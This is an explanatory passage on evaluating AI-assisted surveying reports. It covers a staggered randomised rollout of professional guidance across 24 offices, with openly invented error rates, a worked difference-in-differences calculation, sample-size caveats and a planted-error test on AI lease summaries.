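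A professional body can deal with this by introducing its guidance in stages. Suppose 24 offices take part, all of which already follow a general AI framework. The body draws lots to decide which eight switch to the profession's own guidance in April, which in July and which in October. If the offices chose their own dates, the most careful would probably go first. Every quarter, reviewers who don't know the dates check a random sample of each office's reports. In July, the software supplier also releases a better model to everyone. The error rates here are invented:

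| Offices | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in April | 6% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Switch in July | 6% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Switch in October | 6% | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The July offices improved by three percentage points when they switched. Over the same months, the October offices improved by one point without switching, presumably because of the new model. The guidance therefore accounts for the other two points:

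(6 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 2.

The results from the April offices support the same conclusion, since those offices improved by two points while the others stayed at 6%. By the last quarter, every office has switched to the guidance, so there are none without it left for comparison. The April offices still do as well as those that have just started, so there is no sign that people have begun to forget the guidance.

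Because every office began with a general framework, the result would also show whether replacing general guidance with the profession's own reduces errors, which bears on the question the 161 studies left open. If the switch came with a training day, the body would need to offer the waiting offices a day's training on the general framework. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether the guidance or the training had helped.

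Real results would be much less clear. If each office supplied 50 reports a quarter, a fall in the error rate from 6% to 4% in a group of eight offices would mean 16 errors instead of 24, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Reports from one office also tend to resemble each other because the same people write them, so 400 reports from eight offices provide less information than 400 from separate firms. The body would need to include many more offices or count something more common than serious errors.

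The professional body could test its guidance by counting how often surveyors catch a planted error. Each participant would receive a practice lease with an AI summary that omits the break clause. If the guidance raised the share who notice from 50% to 70%, a test with about 90 surveyors in each group, with and without the guidance, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test could give an answer within weeks, but it measures decisions instead of harm, so the body should still follow real reports.

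*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for planning and judging randomised studies of how AI affects people's work, emphasising transparency and replication. For the office comparison, the body should publish its definition of a serious error and its main calculation before the first office switches. Otherwise it could choose the definition that makes its guidance look best. Reviewers should also sample from all reports, including those written without AI. An office might stop using AI for difficult leases, which would lower the error rate of its AI-assisted reports without improving its work.

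Clients of the October offices wait six months longer for any benefit. This is easier to justify if the body couldn't have trained all 24 offices at once. Reviewers who find a serious error at any office have to tell that office immediately so that it can warn the client. The October offices will learn from these reports and make fewer mistakes while they wait, so the study will probably underestimate the guidance's effect.
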